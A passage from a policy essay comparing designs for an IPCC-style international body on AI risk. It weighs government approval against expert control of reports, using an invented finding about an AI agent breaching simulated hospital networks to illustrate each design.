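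Robert Trager worked on that proposal and also helped write the Oxford plan, which is meant to get both speed and political support from a single body. The experts' text would stand unless 27 of the 40 states on the council voted to change it. A lone government could add a footnote but not delay a sentence the way it can in the IPCC.

The two-thirds voting rule would remove the single-country veto. Any 14 states could still stop the council from approving the annual report, although the working groups would already have published their drafts. Unlike the IPCC, the plan doesn't let authors refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, so 27 governments could vote a false statement into the text. A body that adopts the two-thirds rule should also let authors refuse such changes.

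Bommasani would give the task to scientists. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Shortly before the UN panel was created, he argued that AI had no established process for forming a consensus. He suggests using NeurIPS, the annual AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. It could start with a standing working group, a track for papers on disputed policy questions, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

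He expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided, and replies that people who disagree about the biggest risks can still agree on how to measure them, such as which tests of a system's hacking ability are reliable. He also admits that AI companies fund much of the conference and are well represented among its attendees and leaders. He thinks its existing rules on conflicts of interest could handle this, but those rules cover reviews of individual papers. Deciding what the field collectively tells lawmakers would put much more money at stake.

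Velasco and colleagues are more positive about the UN panel. They want scientific assessment kept separate from regulation, as it is in the radiation committee, and faster reports than the IPCC's. They also want to draw on companies' knowledge without introducing conflicts of interest, but their brief gives few details of how to do this. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office, and so is assessing the panel as a UN insider.

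Participants in the 2026 risk-modelling workshop liked the idea of one body that compares many independent risk models, as the IPCC does for climate. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the IPCC's consensus rule exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that AI developers and their home governments would have similar incentives. They add that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change. Its projections have a more mixed record than that, but the warning about pressure doesn't depend on this claim.

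The workshop produced no design that would protect a body from this pressure while keeping participation broad. The problem was already open in 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and others for an IPCC-style panel on AI safety. The proposal listed "escaping politicization" among the issues still to discuss.

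### One finding under three designs

An invented finding shows what these choices would mean in practice. Experts test an AI agent that anyone can download and write this draft:

"The agent broke into 14 of 20 simulated hospital networks without human help, and into 5 of 20 after they received current security updates. Criminals are likely to use such an agent to shut down a hospital within two years (medium confidence)."

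The body could submit this draft to governments for line-by-line approval, let experts decide the text after governments comment, or publish the experts' report and have governments negotiate a separate statement about it. The outcomes in the table are guesses based on how governments and authors have behaved in the IPCC.

| | Full government approval | Expert control with government comments | Technical report plus government statement |
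|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "AI tools may, in some circumstances, increase risks to health networks that are not adequately maintained." | The draft, with a note on the test's limits and a dissent from two experts | The experts' text, and a statement that governments "recognise that AI agents can break into hospital networks" |
| Time after the tests | Ten months | Four months | Four months for the report, eight for the statement |
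| Likely backing | Every government present, for a weak sentence | Whichever governments choose to cite it | Most governments for the statement, with the exceptions named |

#### Full government approval

The experts finish their draft in four months, and government review and the approval session take another six. The agent developer's home government objects to the words "anyone can download", which it reads as an attack on open models. Another government says 20 simulated networks can't represent its hospitals. The experts refuse to call the agent harmless, because that would contradict the chapter, but they can't stop governments from deleting the test results from the summary.

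By the time the sentence is published, the newest agents can handle tasks roughly three to six times as complex as the one the experts tested, if the UN panel's estimate holds. A hospital manager learns very little from the sentence, but a health minister can quote it to any other government that took part, and none of them can easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda.

#### Expert control with government comments

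Governments and companies get three weeks to comment. One company points out that no security staff were defending the simulated networks, and the experts add this to the text. The developer's home government asks the experts to remove the phrase "anyone can download", but they decline and publish their reasons. Two experts put the chance of a criminal attack at 30%, well below "likely", because they think criminals have easier ways to shut down a hospital. The report prints their reasons beside the main finding.

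The finding reaches hospitals while it is still useful. But no government has committed itself to anything, and one that dislikes the report can ignore it. The experts also have to defend their independence, since they can't point to governments that checked the text.

#### A separate government statement

In this design, the experts publish the same report after four months. Governments then have four more months to agree on a short statement about it, but they can't change the report itself. If they miss the deadline, the report still stands, and the body publishes a list of the governments that supported the last draft of the statement.

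Delegates might spend most of that time on whether to "recognise" the finding or merely "note" it, much as climate delegates fought over "welcome" after the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. Journalists and ministers might read only the statement, so the body should print the experts' finding directly above it. Governments could also pressure the experts before publication, which is a reason to publish all the governments' comments.

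This looks like the best of the three designs for an AI body. It protects the numbers that governments would probably delete, and still gives governments their own text to defend. Evidence from the IPCC supports the concern about deletions. The idea that governments would feel bound by a separate statement is based on analogy, mainly with the radiation committee, whose reports the UN General Assembly acknowledges by resolution without editing.

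### Winning governments over and helping experts learn

None of these designs would do much to change the minds of the two experts who disagreed about hospitals. Full approval would remove their 30% estimate along with everyone else's, and the other two designs would print it without resolving the disagreement.

A joint test might help the two sides learn from each other. Suppose the two dissenters' colleagues put the chance of an attack at 80%, mainly because they think the agent would also defeat networks with security staff on duty. Both sides could agree to repeat the test with staff defending the networks, and each could write down beforehand which results would change its estimate. They would give their estimates privately before the test, after it and a year later. If the agent still broke into 12 of 20 networks, the dissenters would have to raise their estimate or explain why criminals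 would still prefer other methods, which would at least show what to investigate next.

This kind of work needs a small group, not 40 governments, with equal access to the agent and a question narrow enough for a test to answer. The satellite dispute and the ozone panels suggest that rivals are most likely to learn from narrow questions, though applying this to AI is reasoning by analogy. Including officials who follow their governments' instructions would probably make the work harder, because experts might avoid answers that embarrass their own country.

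A body that wants government backing needs a broad agenda, because many countries care more about gaining access to AI than about its most extreme risks. It should also include as many countries as possible and use wording that nearly all of them can accept. Each of these choices leaves experts less time to work through narrow disputes and gives them more reason to settle for vague language.

Governments may see a body designed for learning as a private club of specialists, especially if it spends a year on one question about hospital networks and concludes that the experts still disagree. Bommasani's conference would face this problem because governments have no formal role in it, though it has the prestige and research norms that the professional forum hypothesis calls for. His surveys before and after the conference come closer to measuring learning than anything else in these proposals,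 but they would need a later follow-up and a comparison group.

One organisation could manage both the experts' work and the governments' negotiations if it kept them separate. Small groups of rival experts would work on narrow questions, and their results would go into the technical report. Governments would negotiate their statement afterwards. Pouget and colleagues identified the danger of tying a scientific report to a political one, and that danger would also arise inside a single organisation. The expert groups should therefore have their own budget and publication dates, and no expert should have to defend a private estimate to a government.
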